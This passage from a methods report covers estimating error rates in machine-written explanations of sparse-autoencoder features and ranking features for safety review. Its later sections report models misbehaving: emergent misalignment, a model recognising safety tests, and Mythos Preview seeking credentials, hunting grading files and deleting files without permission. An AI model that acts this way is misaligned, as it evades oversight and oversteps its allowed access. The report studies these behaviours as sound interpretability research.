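These margins rely on the normal approximation. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that this approximation performs poorly for the original Rogan–Gladen interval. A team could instead adopt the adjusted interval that Lee and colleagues use.

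A more basic difficulty is that Se, if measured on seeded errors, must also hold for real ones. Edwards and colleagues stress that the rates must be the same for the items being judged as for the examples used to measure them. If reviewers catch 90% of the seeded errors but only 60% of the real ones, and raise no false alarms, the corrected estimate of the error rate will be a third too low.

### When the hit rate drifts

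Reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates can also change within a session. The Rogan–Gladen estimator's bias disappears in large samples, but *From case counts to probability sampling* notes that this holds only if the test's accuracy stays constant.

Even a shift as small as the one in the Norwegian mammography data would bias the estimate. It would lower a reviewer's hit rate from 84% to 80% and false alarm rate from 16% to 12%. If the team corrected all its results with the rates from the start of the session, its estimate of the share of wrong explanations would fall from the true 38% at the start to 32% at the end. With a steady drift, the session as a whole would give about 35%. Reviewing more explanations would narrow the interval around that figure without correcting the error. If only 4% of explanations were wrong, the late reviews would give an impossible estimate of about −1.9%.

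The order in which reviewers read features can make the problem worse. The earlier dictionary has error rates of 20% in the more active half and 56% in the less active half. Suppose reviewers always read the more active features in the first half of a session, when their hit rate is 84%, and the less active ones in the second half, when it is 60%. The team rechecks every flag, so there are no false alarms, and corrects all its results using the average hit rate of 72%.

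| Features | True error rate | Estimate with active features first | Estimate in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| More active half | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| Less active half | 56% | 47% | 56% |
| All | 38% | 35% | 38% |

Random order gives both groups the same mix of reviews from fresh and tired reviewers, so the average hit rate applies to both even though the drift continues. The team must still measure that average with seeded errors spread across the whole session. It should also assign explanations to reviewers at random, so that one strict reviewer doesn't make one group look worse.

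### Combining human reviews with a model's judgements

A language model could judge all million explanations, but its mistakes would bias the estimate. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small human sample to measure and remove that bias. For an error rate, the estimate is

(share the model flags in the rest of the dictionary) − (share the model flags in the human sample − share the people flag there)

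Suppose the model flags 80% of wrong explanations and 10% of sound ones. If 38% of the dictionary's explanations are wrong, it would flag 36.6% of them all. In the sample that humans review, it would flag about 1.4 percentage points fewer explanations than the reviewers do. Adding that difference to 36.6% gives the true error rate of 38%.

The interval can be narrower than one from human reviews alone because the human reviews are needed only to estimate the model's average error. Its width depends mainly on how much the gap between the model's and reviewers' verdicts varies across explanations. In this example, 3,000 human reviews combined with the model's verdicts are as informative as about 5,100 human reviews alone.

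With a poor model, the method can do worse than ignoring the model. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) solves this with a multiplier that reduces the model's influence when its judgements are less useful. The table compares this version with the original method and with the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to the model's verdicts. All three use 3,000 accurate human reviews. The margins are in percentage points.

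| Model judge | People only | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of wrong and 10% of sound explanations | ±1.7 | ±1.7 | ±1.3 | ±1.2 |
| Flags 60% of wrong and 30% of sound explanations | ±1.7 | ±5.6 | ±2.1 | ±1.7 |

The Rogan–Gladen formula does so badly with the weaker model because it divides by Se + Sp − 1, which is only 0.3. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the variance grows with the inverse square of this number.

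Researchers disagree about whether to use prediction-powered inference or Rogan–Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it can remain unbiased when the human-labelled examples contain a different share of errors than the full set.

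The choice between PPI++ and Rogan–Gladen should depend on where the human labels come from. If the reviewers read a random sample of the dictionary, its mix of errors should match the rest, and PPI++ is the better choice. If the labels come from seeded errors or another dictionary, the mix probably won't match. Rogan–Gladen can handle that mismatch, but only if the model catches the same share of errors in the labeled set as in the dictionary being judged.

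Both approaches treat the human verdicts as correct. If reviewers miss 30% of wrong explanations, prediction-powered inference will also underestimate the share that are wrong, so the team still has to correct for those misses. The team should also hide the model's verdicts from reviewers until they have given their own, as it should with automated scores.

### Ten dangerous explanations in a million

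Suppose ten of the million explanations hide something dangerous. A random sample of 3,000 would contain 0.03 of them on average and would have a 97% chance of containing none. If reviewers caught 70% of the dangerous explanations they read, they would have a 2% chance of catching any.

The rule of three would then put the upper limit at about 1,000 dangerous explanations, or 1,400 after correcting for the hit rate. The reviewers couldn't tell this dictionary from one with no dangerous explanations.

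A model's judgements wouldn't make the estimate precise enough. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of sound explanations, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The 3,000 human reviews could correct that total only to within about 3,600, which is far too imprecise to detect ten real cases.

The reviewers would have to read about 259,000 random explanations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. That would take 8,600 hours.

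## Can automated scores choose which explanations a person reads?

If 5% of the million explanations are wrong, 3,000 random reviews will turn up about 150 of the 50,000 errors, and the other 2,850 reviews will go to sound explanations. Triage is meant to direct more of the reviews to errors. The team gives every explanation an automated score, accepts those with high scores unread and sends those with low scores to people. It then audits a random sample of the accepted explanations to estimate how many errors got through.

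Even perfect triage would leave most of the dictionary's errors in place. If the score picked out 3,000 wrong explanations and reviewers corrected them all, they would fix 6% of the errors and leave 47,000. Triage also helps less when errors are common. Under the strict SPAR standard, which 38% of explanations failed, 3,000 random reviews would find 1,140 errors, so reviews guided by a perfect score could find at most 2.6 times as many.

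### How good does the score have to be?

Suppose the scores of wrong and sound explanations follow normal distributions of equal width, with wrong explanations scoring lower on average. The table shows what the reviewers would find if they read the 3,000 lowest-scoring explanations and judged them all correctly. As for a human reviewer, d′ is the distance between the two means, in standard deviations.

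| How well the score separates wrong from sound | Errors among the 3,000 | Share of all 50,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (d′ = 0) | 150 | 0.3% |
| d′ = 0.5 | 540 | 1.1% |
| d′ = 1 | 1,360 | 2.7% |
| d′ = 2 | 2,840 | 5.7% |
| Perfectly | 3,000 | 6% |

Even a weak score would more than triple the number of errors found. However, this calculation assumes that scores follow a normal curve, and it depends on the lowest 0.3%, where real scores are least likely to do so. Some features at the bottom may have no good short explanation. Sound explanations can also end up there. The SPAR researchers' own explanations, for example, scored little better than guessing.

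### Where people and models agree

The case for triage rests on studies that compare people's judgements with automated ones. In the largest, Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*) read sets of five passages, four of which activated a feature, and tried to pick the one that didn't. They averaged 65% correct, against 20% for guessing. Most of the features they found hard were also hard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did the same task.

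In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators to explain features themselves and then predict which of 15 new passages would activate each one. GPT-5-mini made the same kind of predictions from another model's explanations. In the study by Liu and colleagues, blinded experts rated how well an explanation connected a feature's input to its effect on the output. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), at the healthcare company Doctolib, gave medical experts an explanation and a passage and asked whether the feature would be active.

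| Study | Features | How the researchers chose them | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 56 | About 14 from each of four layers | The researchers | 0.85 with the model's accuracy |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 | Sampled from two types of autoencoder | Three annotators | 0.74 with the model's scores |
| Liu and colleagues | 40 | Spread across low, middle and high scores | Two experts | 0.81 and 0.78 with the score |
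| Bouchacourt and Brison | 30 | At random from the 60 best-scoring | Five medical experts | 0.81 with actual activation |

These correlations are high, but none of the studies directly tests whether low-scoring explanations of what activates a feature are more often wrong, which is what matters for triage. Paulo and Belrose used no explanations, so their result shows that models can identify which features are easy to understand, but such features can still have bad explanations. Jin's annotators wrote their own explanations, so that study also partly compares features.

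The study by Liu and colleagues has the best design for answering this question, because it covers the whole range of scores. If the experts and the score had agreed only about the best features, the correlation would have been much lower. When the researchers reduced the ratings to pass or fail, the experts agreed with the score on 38 and 37 of the 40 features. But the experts were judging an explanation of how input relates to output, which most dictionaries don't have.

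Bouchacourt and Brison tested only high-scoring explanations. Their experts' pooled predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages, which is encouraging evidence about such explanations, though from a small sample. The study can't show that the score separates good explanations from bad ones, because the experts never saw any low-scoring ones.

### Would the same explanations score low next time?

To be useful, a low score should stay low when the team draws new test passages. Low scores often didn't stay low when van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features from each of two language models under changing conditions. They measured repeatability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and they count 0.75 or more as good. The table lists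 the smaller model first.

| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw of passages | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| The explainer | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the explanation | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Across four collections of text, the smaller model's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but individual features' scores rose and fell. The ten features with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. The researchers looked at the top of the ranking, but scores this unstable would change the order at the bottom too.

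Suppose a score would separate wrong from sound explanations with a d′ of 2 if it were perfectly repeatable. With a repeatability of 0.18, noise would reduce d′ to about 0.8, and the 3,000 lowest-scoring explanations would include roughly 1,000 errors instead of 2,840. Many of the others would be sound explanations that scored low by chance.

The team could average several draws. If one draw has repeatability r, the average of n draws has

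nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Detection would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75 at the smaller model's value and about 40 at the larger model's. This assumes that, with the explanation fixed, scores would vary as much between draws as they did in the experiment. More draws would take more computation but none of the reviewers' time.

The agreement studies don't contradict these results. Jin's annotators saw the same passages as the models, so they could agree about a feature even if a different sample of passages would have changed both judgments. Paulo and Belrose gave Claude 50 sets of passages for each feature, which would have made its accuracy more stable.

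### High scores without the explanation

A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Chen replaced the model that checks the marked tokens with a rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked.

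The rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages that get a yes and the share of non-activating passages that get a no. Guessing scores 0.5.

The cue came from how the software built the test. It cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which landed on the middle token 91.3% of the time, so the marks in these passages nearly always included the middle token. In the non-activating passages, the software always marked the same few positions, which almost never included the middle token.

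Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had run. If the marks in non-activating passages were instead at random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and no longer reliably beat the models. A second rule, which doesn't depend on this inference, only counted marks and scored 0.969. Non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average, and activating ones had 1.9.

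Other software has related faults. Delphi, which the SPAR researchers used, no longer centres its passages by default, but it always marks the same position in non-activating passages. A rule based on that position scored 0.978. Delphi also reuses passages, so the explainer had already used 10 of the 50 activating passages in each feature's test to write the explanation. SAEBench shows its test passages without marks, so rules based on the position of the marks cannot be applied.

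None of this proves that the scoring models used the cue. The cue pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 stored items per model, so only those items could show whether the models followed it. The models got most of them right, accepting nine or ten of the 11 activating passages with an unmarked middle token and rejecting all five non-activating passages with a marked one. Randomly assigned explanations also scored only 0.51 in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, which would be odd if the models simply followed the marks.

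For triage, the order of the scores matters more than their level. Chen tested whether the position cue affects that order, using 49 features and Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Jev predicted activations in the stored passages and in ordinary text cut at random points, which removes the cue. The average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the randomly cut text, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower, but the two rankings correlated at 0.73. Chen concluded that the test did not show that the cue changes the order of the features.

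The test doesn't show that the order is safe, either. It covered one scorer and one dictionary, and it used predicted activations instead of fuzzing. Feature rankings from two halves of the same passages correlated at about 0.9, which was higher than the correlation between rankings from the two kinds of passage. So chance alone doesn't explain the change in order, although the two kinds also differed in length and in the share of passages that activated the feature.

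Fixed cut-offs are risky because an explanation that scores 0.84 may be well above chance but still below what a rule could score without using the explanation. A team could check its scores by swapping explanations among a few hundred features and rescoring them. If the swapped explanations still scored well, the score couldn't detect wrong ones. Jev's score in ordinary text fell from 0.331 to 0.013 after such a swap.

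### Disagreement and weak activations

A team can also look for explanations that get different results from two models. When Liu and colleagues repeated their tests with a second model, the pass-or-fail result changed for 13% of the output explanations and 20% of those connecting input to output. At those rates, the imagined dictionary would have between 130,000 and 200,000 such explanations, far more than 3,000 reviews could cover. The team could still narrow the search by selecting those that also have low scores.

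Comparing the wording of two explanations is less promising. Van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations remained very similar by standard text-similarity measures even when their scores changed a great deal. "Stop after don't" and "stop after don't or won't" look alike, but only one is accurate. It would be better to compare the predictions each explanation implies and show the reviewer the passages where those predictions differ.

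Choosing explanations by automated score requires scoring them on many passages. Chen scored 105 competing explanations of the same 49 features, and for 25% to 31% of features, the top-scoring explanation differed between two halves of the same set of passages. Chen concluded that ten passages per feature were too few to determine the ranking.

Testing explanations on weak activations could expose faults such as the one in the buffer explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that a test limited to the strongest inputs measures only recall, the share of those inputs that contain the named concept. EleutherAI draws activating passages for detection from every tenth of the activation range, so a team could score each tenth separately and look for explanations that score well in the top tenths and badly in the lower ones.

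Scores normally drop somewhat as activations weaken. In the odd-one-out task, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher for the strongest tenth of activations than for the weakest tenth, so the team should flag only features whose scores fall much more than usual. Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five passages activated the feature, one of them at a different strength. When that passage was among the weakest and the other four were among the strongest, the open model Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. This suggests that strong and weak activations often differ in a way a model can recognise.

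All these signals are most useful when mistakes are accidental, and the model that writes the explanations may not err at random.

### Choosing what raters see

Triage can also select the material for judging a single explanation. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, refined their method of having people label only the most informative images. They measured the match between an explanation and a neuron as a correlation, which is the average over all 50,000 images of

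ā(x) · c̄(x)

where ā is the neuron's activity on image x and c̄ is whether the concept is present, both rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may contain no image of the concept and reveal almost nothing about the correlation.

Importance sampling favours the images that contribute most. Ideally, each image's chance of selection would be proportional to the size of ā · c̄, but c̄ is unknown until people have labelled the images. The researchers therefore used guesses from SigLIP, an inexpensive model that matches images to text. They drew images from a mixture of 80% guided and 20% uniform sampling. To correct for the uneven sampling, they gave an image a tenth of the weight if it was ten times as likely to appear as in a uniform sample.

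Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk made errors in about 23% of their ratings, so instead of taking a majority vote, the researchers calculated the probability that the concept was present given all the ratings. For example, if a concept appears in 5% of images and two of three raters say it is in a particular image, a majority vote counts it as present. The calculated probability is only 15%, because the concept is so rare that the two yeses are more likely to be mistakes. If all three say yes, the probability rises to 66%. SigLIP's estimate for the particular image can also be used as the starting probability in place of the 5%.

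Oikarinen and colleagues report that guided sampling reduced the number of images needed about 13-fold, and pooling reduced the ratings per image about threefold. Together they cut the cost of judging 1,000 explanations from about $90,000 to $2,160. These figures replace the larger savings in the 2025 draft, which included a thirtyfold gain from sampling alone.

How much guided sampling helps depends on how well the guiding model, SigLIP, recognises a neuron's concept. For neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, guided sampling reduced the average error from 68% of the true correlation to 9%. Where SigLIP did little better than guessing, the error was about 27% with or without guided sampling.

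The best mix of people and models also depends on how many human ratings are available. According to the supplement to *Beyond Top Activations*, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation. With fewer than 100 ratings, the researchers recommend relying on the model, and with 100 to 1,000, combining both. Human ratings alone did best only above 1,000.

Their main study used 540 ratings per explanation, from three people who each judged 180 images. At three seconds a passage, 540 ratings would take the four reviewers a combined 27 minutes per feature, so they would get through about 220 features in 100 combined hours. The method is therefore better suited to measuring a few hundred explanations accurately than to sorting a million.

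Feature reviewers could still borrow guided selection. If a model chose some of the 40 passages because the feature's activity didn't match the explanation, "Buffy" would appear near the top of the page. The page would then show more exceptions than a random selection, so the team should tell reviewers how it chose the passages. Otherwise, reviewers may reject explanations that are mostly right.

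### Mammography and litigation

The strongest evidence that triage can work comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Software gave each set of mammograms a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk cases and two read the high-risk ones, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every case. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, with no increase in false alarms. In the interim results, the AI group had needed 44% fewer readings.

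The trial supports giving more attention to suspicious cases, but it did not test accepting cases unread, because a radiologist still read every woman's mammograms. The radiologists also saw the software's marks, so the result combines the effects of triage and computer assistance.

Screening programmes can also find out later what they missed, because overlooked cancers may cause symptoms before the next appointment. Such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong explanations produce no similar warning, so a team that accepts explanations unread has to search for the wrong ones.

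Lawyers routinely use automated scores to choose which documents people read. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over its relevant documents. Software can learn from lawyers' judgements of a small set and rank the rest, so that people read only the top of the ranking. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared this method with full manual review. The ranking method found about 77% of relevant documents on average, compared with 59% for manual review, even though people using it looked at only about 2% of the collection.

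Lawyers check the unread pile by drawing a random sample from it and counting the relevant documents, which they call an elusion test. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the 2012 case in which a US court first approved such software, the plan for about three million documents included a final sample of 2,399 from the discarded pile. If a sample of that size contained 24 relevant documents, or 1%, it would mean that nearly 30,000 relevant documents remained in the pile. Lawyers who had found 60,000 would then have missed about a third of the relevant documents.

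An audit of accepted explanations could mislead a team in the same way. If the score had a d′ of 1 and reviewers corrected every error among the 3,000 lowest-scoring explanations, about 95% of the accepted explanations would be sound. The team might conclude that triage had worked, although reviewers had found fewer than 3% of the errors and the accepted explanations were hardly better than the original dictionary.

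### Dividing the 3,000 reviews

An audit is more informative when the team compares it with the low scorers. Suppose the score has a d′ of 1 and reviewers read the 2,000 lowest scorers plus 1,000 random explanations from the accepted pile. They would find about 970 errors in the first group and 49 in the second, which in total is about 340 fewer than if all 3,000 reviews had gone to low scorers.

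In return, they would learn that the accepted pile has an error rate of 4.9%, give or take 1.3 percentage points, and that low-scoring explanations are about ten times as likely to be wrong. They could also check which combination of scores, disagreements and weak-activation results best predicts the errors they found, and use it to improve the ranking, as the lawyers' software does with their verdicts.

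The team should shuffle the two groups together and hide the scores. Throughout the job, about a third of the explanations reviewers see would then be wrong. This avoids long runs of sound explanations, which make reviewers reluctant to flag faults, and a falling error rate, which can lead them to count more things as faults. Mixing the groups this way also prevents reviewers from treating the audit as a formality.

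The team can judge the score after the first 300 reviews, when it would have about 200 verdicts on low scorers and 100 on accepted explanations. If the two groups had similar error rates, the score would not be helping to find errors, and the team could use the remaining 90 hours to review a random sample.

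## Which features should people examine first when safety is at stake?

Automated scores help a team find explanations that are likely to be wrong, but they don't measure how much an error would matter. A low-scoring explanation may be wrong without doing any harm, and a company may decide that its model is safe to release partly because of a wrong explanation that scored 0.9. When safety is at stake, a team can instead rank features by the consequences of an error and start with those that an important decision depends on, whatever their scores.

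The expected benefit of reviewing an explanation is roughly the chance that it is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer notices, times the harm the error would do. Suppose one explanation has a 50% chance of being wrong and an error would waste an hour of work, while another has a 5% chance of being wrong and an error would waste 200 hours. If reviewers notice 84% of errors, reviewing the first saves about 25 minutes on average and reviewing the second saves more than eight hours. In practice nobody knows the harm beforehand, so researchers rank features by something they can observe.

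### Searching explanations for a topic

The easiest method is to search the explanations for words such as "deception" or "sabotage". Besides the deception and power-seeking features already mentioned, Templeton and colleagues found features for bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous or criminal content, so a team could add words for these to its search.

When a topic is rare, most of the search results may be wrong. Suppose 200 of the million features respond to deception, and 160 of their explanations mention it. If one in 2,000 of the other explanations mentions deception by mistake, a search for deception also returns about 500 unrelated features. Reviewers could check all 660 results in 22 hours and would find 76% of them wrong.

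The search would still miss the 40 deception features whose explanations don't mention deception, and these omissions are the more serious problem. For example, it would never return a deception feature whose explanation is just "customer complaints".

A team can avoid this problem by searching the features' activity instead of their explanations. Anthropic did this for its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model) on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (earning credit for a task by exploiting how it is graded). An automated pipeline then built contrasting pairs of texts for each concept and used them to find the matching features. This method can find a feature that has a bad explanation, but only if someone listed the concept.

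### Ranking by change between two versions of a model

If training has made a model behave worse, the features whose activity changed most may help explain why. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this approach to study models that are trained on narrow bad examples and then misbehave much more widely. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, for instance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

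The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after such training on 44 prompts, using a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each one by adding the feature's direction to the model's internal activity, and graded the answers. Ten features stood out, and the researchers interpreted them only at that point, partly by hand and partly with a language model.

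The strongest feature, "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the badly trained versions behave better. Several other features related to sarcasm.

Only four of the ten features were among the 100 that had risen most, and one ranked 573rd, so a team that read only the top 100 would have missed the other six. Some of the explanations, such as "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", also sound harmless, so a search for dangerous topics would probably have missed both.

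Features that become less active can matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity fell most after the same kind of training. Several related to a helpful assistant, and steering showed that they promoted good behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore takes the 200 features whose activity rose most and the 200 whose activity fell most for each subject of bad advice. It then selects from these by reading their explanations, favouring topics such as manipulation and refusal. This last step has the same weakness as a topic search, because a wrong explanation can remove an important feature from the list.

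Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* applies the method to a much longer period of training. Researchers compared an early snapshot of the model with the final one and listed the ten features that had risen most on each of six sets of prompts. One feature is numbered 1,016,802, so the dictionary was probably at least as large as the one the four reviewers face. The lists have 60 entries in total, covering about 44 different features.

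Features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content had become more active on prompts designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising tests. To see whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers suppressed these features and other directions related to fiction or testing, one at a time. The unaltered model never took a misaligned action in 100 test scenarios, but it did so in up to 8% or 9% of them when some of the directions were suppressed. Suppressing ten random features had no such effect. Examining a handful of features had therefore given the company a reason to doubt how far it could trust its own safety tests.

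Large changes in a feature's activity can also be unimportant. On ordinary chat questions, the features whose activity rose most mainly tracked formatting, such as the colon after a speaker's name. In its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic found no clear correlation between how much a feature's activity changed during training and how strongly the feature affected behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that it can be hard to attribute a feature in the later model to the training.

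### Ranking by effect on a behaviour

Steering measures a feature's effect directly, but testing two million features this way would cost too much. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate the effect of every feature from a single model. For feature i at one token of the prompt, the estimate is

δ_i = −(g · d_i) × ((a − ā) · d_i)

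Here d_i is the feature's direction, a is the model's activity at that token, and ā is its average activity over many prompts. The gradient g measures how a small change in activity would affect the model's loss on a given answer. The loss is lower when the answer is more likely. The estimate is large when the model's activity lies further than usual along the feature's direction and that makes the answer more likely. The researchers average the estimate over the prompt, then subtract the same average for a good answer to that prompt.

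They tried this on a model trained to give false health information, using 35 pairs of good and bad answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. Each time they kept the top 100 of about two million features. In both cases, these 100 included more features that could steer the model towards or away from the bad behaviour than did the 100 features that differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one.

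The same feature came first in both cases. GPT-5 read the passages that activated it most strongly and explained it as long-form political argument about policy, governance and ideological conflict. Steering with the feature produced violent and extreme language, and the tokens it promotes include "outrage" and "evil". The explanation may accurately describe the text that activates the feature, but it is little help in predicting what the feature does. Reviewers looking for dangerous features should therefore see examples of steered answers as well as passages.

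A feature's effect can also depend on how strongly researchers amplify or suppress it. In one session, Mythos Preview searched for login credentials that it wasn't supposed to have. Anthropic reduced this behaviour both by strongly amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code", which made the model stop and refuse, and by suppressing the feature, which made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. In other settings, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common, while stronger amplification mostly produced refusals. A team that tested only one strength could mistake such a feature for a safeguard, or overlook it.

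### Ranking by activity on failures

A team can also start from a model's mistakes and check which features were active. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for this called SAEfarer. The paper's example is a model that sorts news articles into four topics, with a dictionary of 6,144 features. For each feature, the tool calculates how often the model misclassified the articles that activate it. Users can also look for a particular mistake, such as technology articles labeled as business.

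Five doctoral students tried the tool for 30 minutes each. At two minutes per feature, that is enough time for about 15 features, or 0.24% of the dictionary. The students generally found the rankings helpful, but many asked to see whole articles instead of short snippets. Without the full text, they couldn't always tell what a feature represented, or whether an error was in the model's prediction or the article's label. The pilot didn't test whether the rankings helped people find real faults faster than browsing.

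Rankings by error rate can also put rare features at the top by chance. Suppose the model misclassifies 10% of articles, and 500 features are each active on only two articles. About five of those features would have a 100% error rate by chance alone. A team should therefore set a minimum number of articles per feature, or adjust for small samples if it wants to keep rare features in the ranking.

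Anthropic looked for misbehaviour in records of Mythos Preview's training. It flagged a record when a feature on its safety list was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. A language model grouped the flagged records and removed groups with innocent causes, such as a story in which a character lies. People then read the most worrying groups. In one record, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that would show how its work was graded. In another, a feature for guilt was active while the model emptied files it had no tool to delete.

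The people doing this work read records of behaviour rather than a list of explanations, so they could compare each explanation with what the model had done. However, a feature that is active during a failure may not have caused it, as Kerrigan and colleagues note about their own rankings. The guilt feature might reflect the model's recognition that the action was wrong, rather than help produce the action.

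### Unknown behaviours and missing features

Researchers can rank features by their effect on a behaviour only if they already know about the behaviour and can recognise it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a relatively easy case. Others had already discovered the misbehaviour, a language model could grade it, and the extra training was brief enough for the harmful changes to stand out.

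The researchers also ranked features using only their activity on the training examples, without any prompts designed to bring out the misbehaviour. The top 100 still included the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features. A reviewer could read these 100 in under three and a half hours and might recognise the problem. But the researchers don't know how well they could test the features' effects without a known behaviour to measure.

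Once a team knows that a feature is dangerous, it can use that feature to look for related problems. The toxic persona feature was more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still passed the misbehaviour tests. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but passed the same tests. Such warnings depend on the feature having been explained correctly.

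A ranking of features will miss any concept that has no feature in the dictionary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a likely example. Researchers tried to use sparse autoencoders to measure whether the model was thinking about how a grader would judge its work, but couldn't. They suspected that the dictionaries had no suitable features or that their method of interpreting features was inadequate.

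A different tool, the natural language autoencoder, did detect this awareness. It writes a description of the model's whole internal state at one token, so it doesn't need a ready-made list of features. The descriptions can include invented details, so the researchers checked them against a simpler measure based on pairs of prompts, one that mentioned grading and one that didn't. The two broadly agreed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that by September 2026 the company was using this tool on records that its monitoring had flagged, with people reviewing the groups of findings. These reviewers are still checking machine-written explanations, but the explanations are of particular moments instead of features.

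A team can at least estimate how much a dictionary leaves out. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so as much as 35% may lie outside them. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes reporting whatever the features don't capture as a separate signal. This would show reviewers that the list is incomplete, but not what is missing.

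### Checking in advance or at the time of use

Reviewers can check explanations in advance or wait until a conclusion depends on them. Suppose an investigation depends on ten features. If the four reviewers had already spent their 100 hours on random explanations, there would be only about a 3% chance that they had read an explanation for any of the ten. Checking all ten when needed would take 20 minutes, or about two hours if each took the 12.5 minutes that people needed to interpret a feature in the image study.

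If these explanations fail as often as those in the SPAR study, about four of the ten would fail the strict standard, and the chance that at least one contained a factual error would be one in three. The rate could be higher if the features came from a search for a rare topic, as in the deception example. Reviewers who see errors this often have little reason to become reluctant to flag them, and a 20-minute session leaves little time for attention to fall.

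However, the person doing the check may want the explanations to be right, because the conclusion depends on them. The team could mix the ten explanations with ten random ones, so that the important ones don't stand out, and give them all to a colleague who doesn't know the conclusion. That would add another 20 minutes.

Anthropic did some checking of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model wrote most of the explanations, and people replaced some for features that interested them. They replaced five of the about 44 explanations on the published lists. This doesn't give an error rate, because people didn't choose the features at random and may have replaced an explanation to make it clearer.

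Reviewers who check only the features with interesting explanations can miss features whose dull explanations are wrong. For example, the feature with the third-largest increase on one set of test scenarios has the explanation "word fragments and partial tokens". That may be accurate, but if it is wrong, nobody will find out, because nothing in the explanation suggests a need to look further. Reading everything on the shortlist, including features with dull explanations, would address this. The table shows how long that would take at two minutes per feature.

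| Investigation | Features at the start | Shortlist | Hours to read the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o after training on bad advice | 2.1 million | 1,000 | 33 |
| Model trained on false health information | About 2 million | 100 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, early and final snapshots | Probably over 1 million | About 44 | 1.5 |

Even the longest of these lists would take only a third of the four reviewers' time.

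Checking explanations at the time of use can't measure the dictionary's overall reliability, because investigations don't select features at random. The team could spend its first ten hours checking 300 randomly chosen explanations, which would estimate the error rate under the strict standard to within about 5.5 percentage points. The remaining 90 hours would be enough to check about 430 explanations, at 12.5 minutes each, as investigations come to depend on them.
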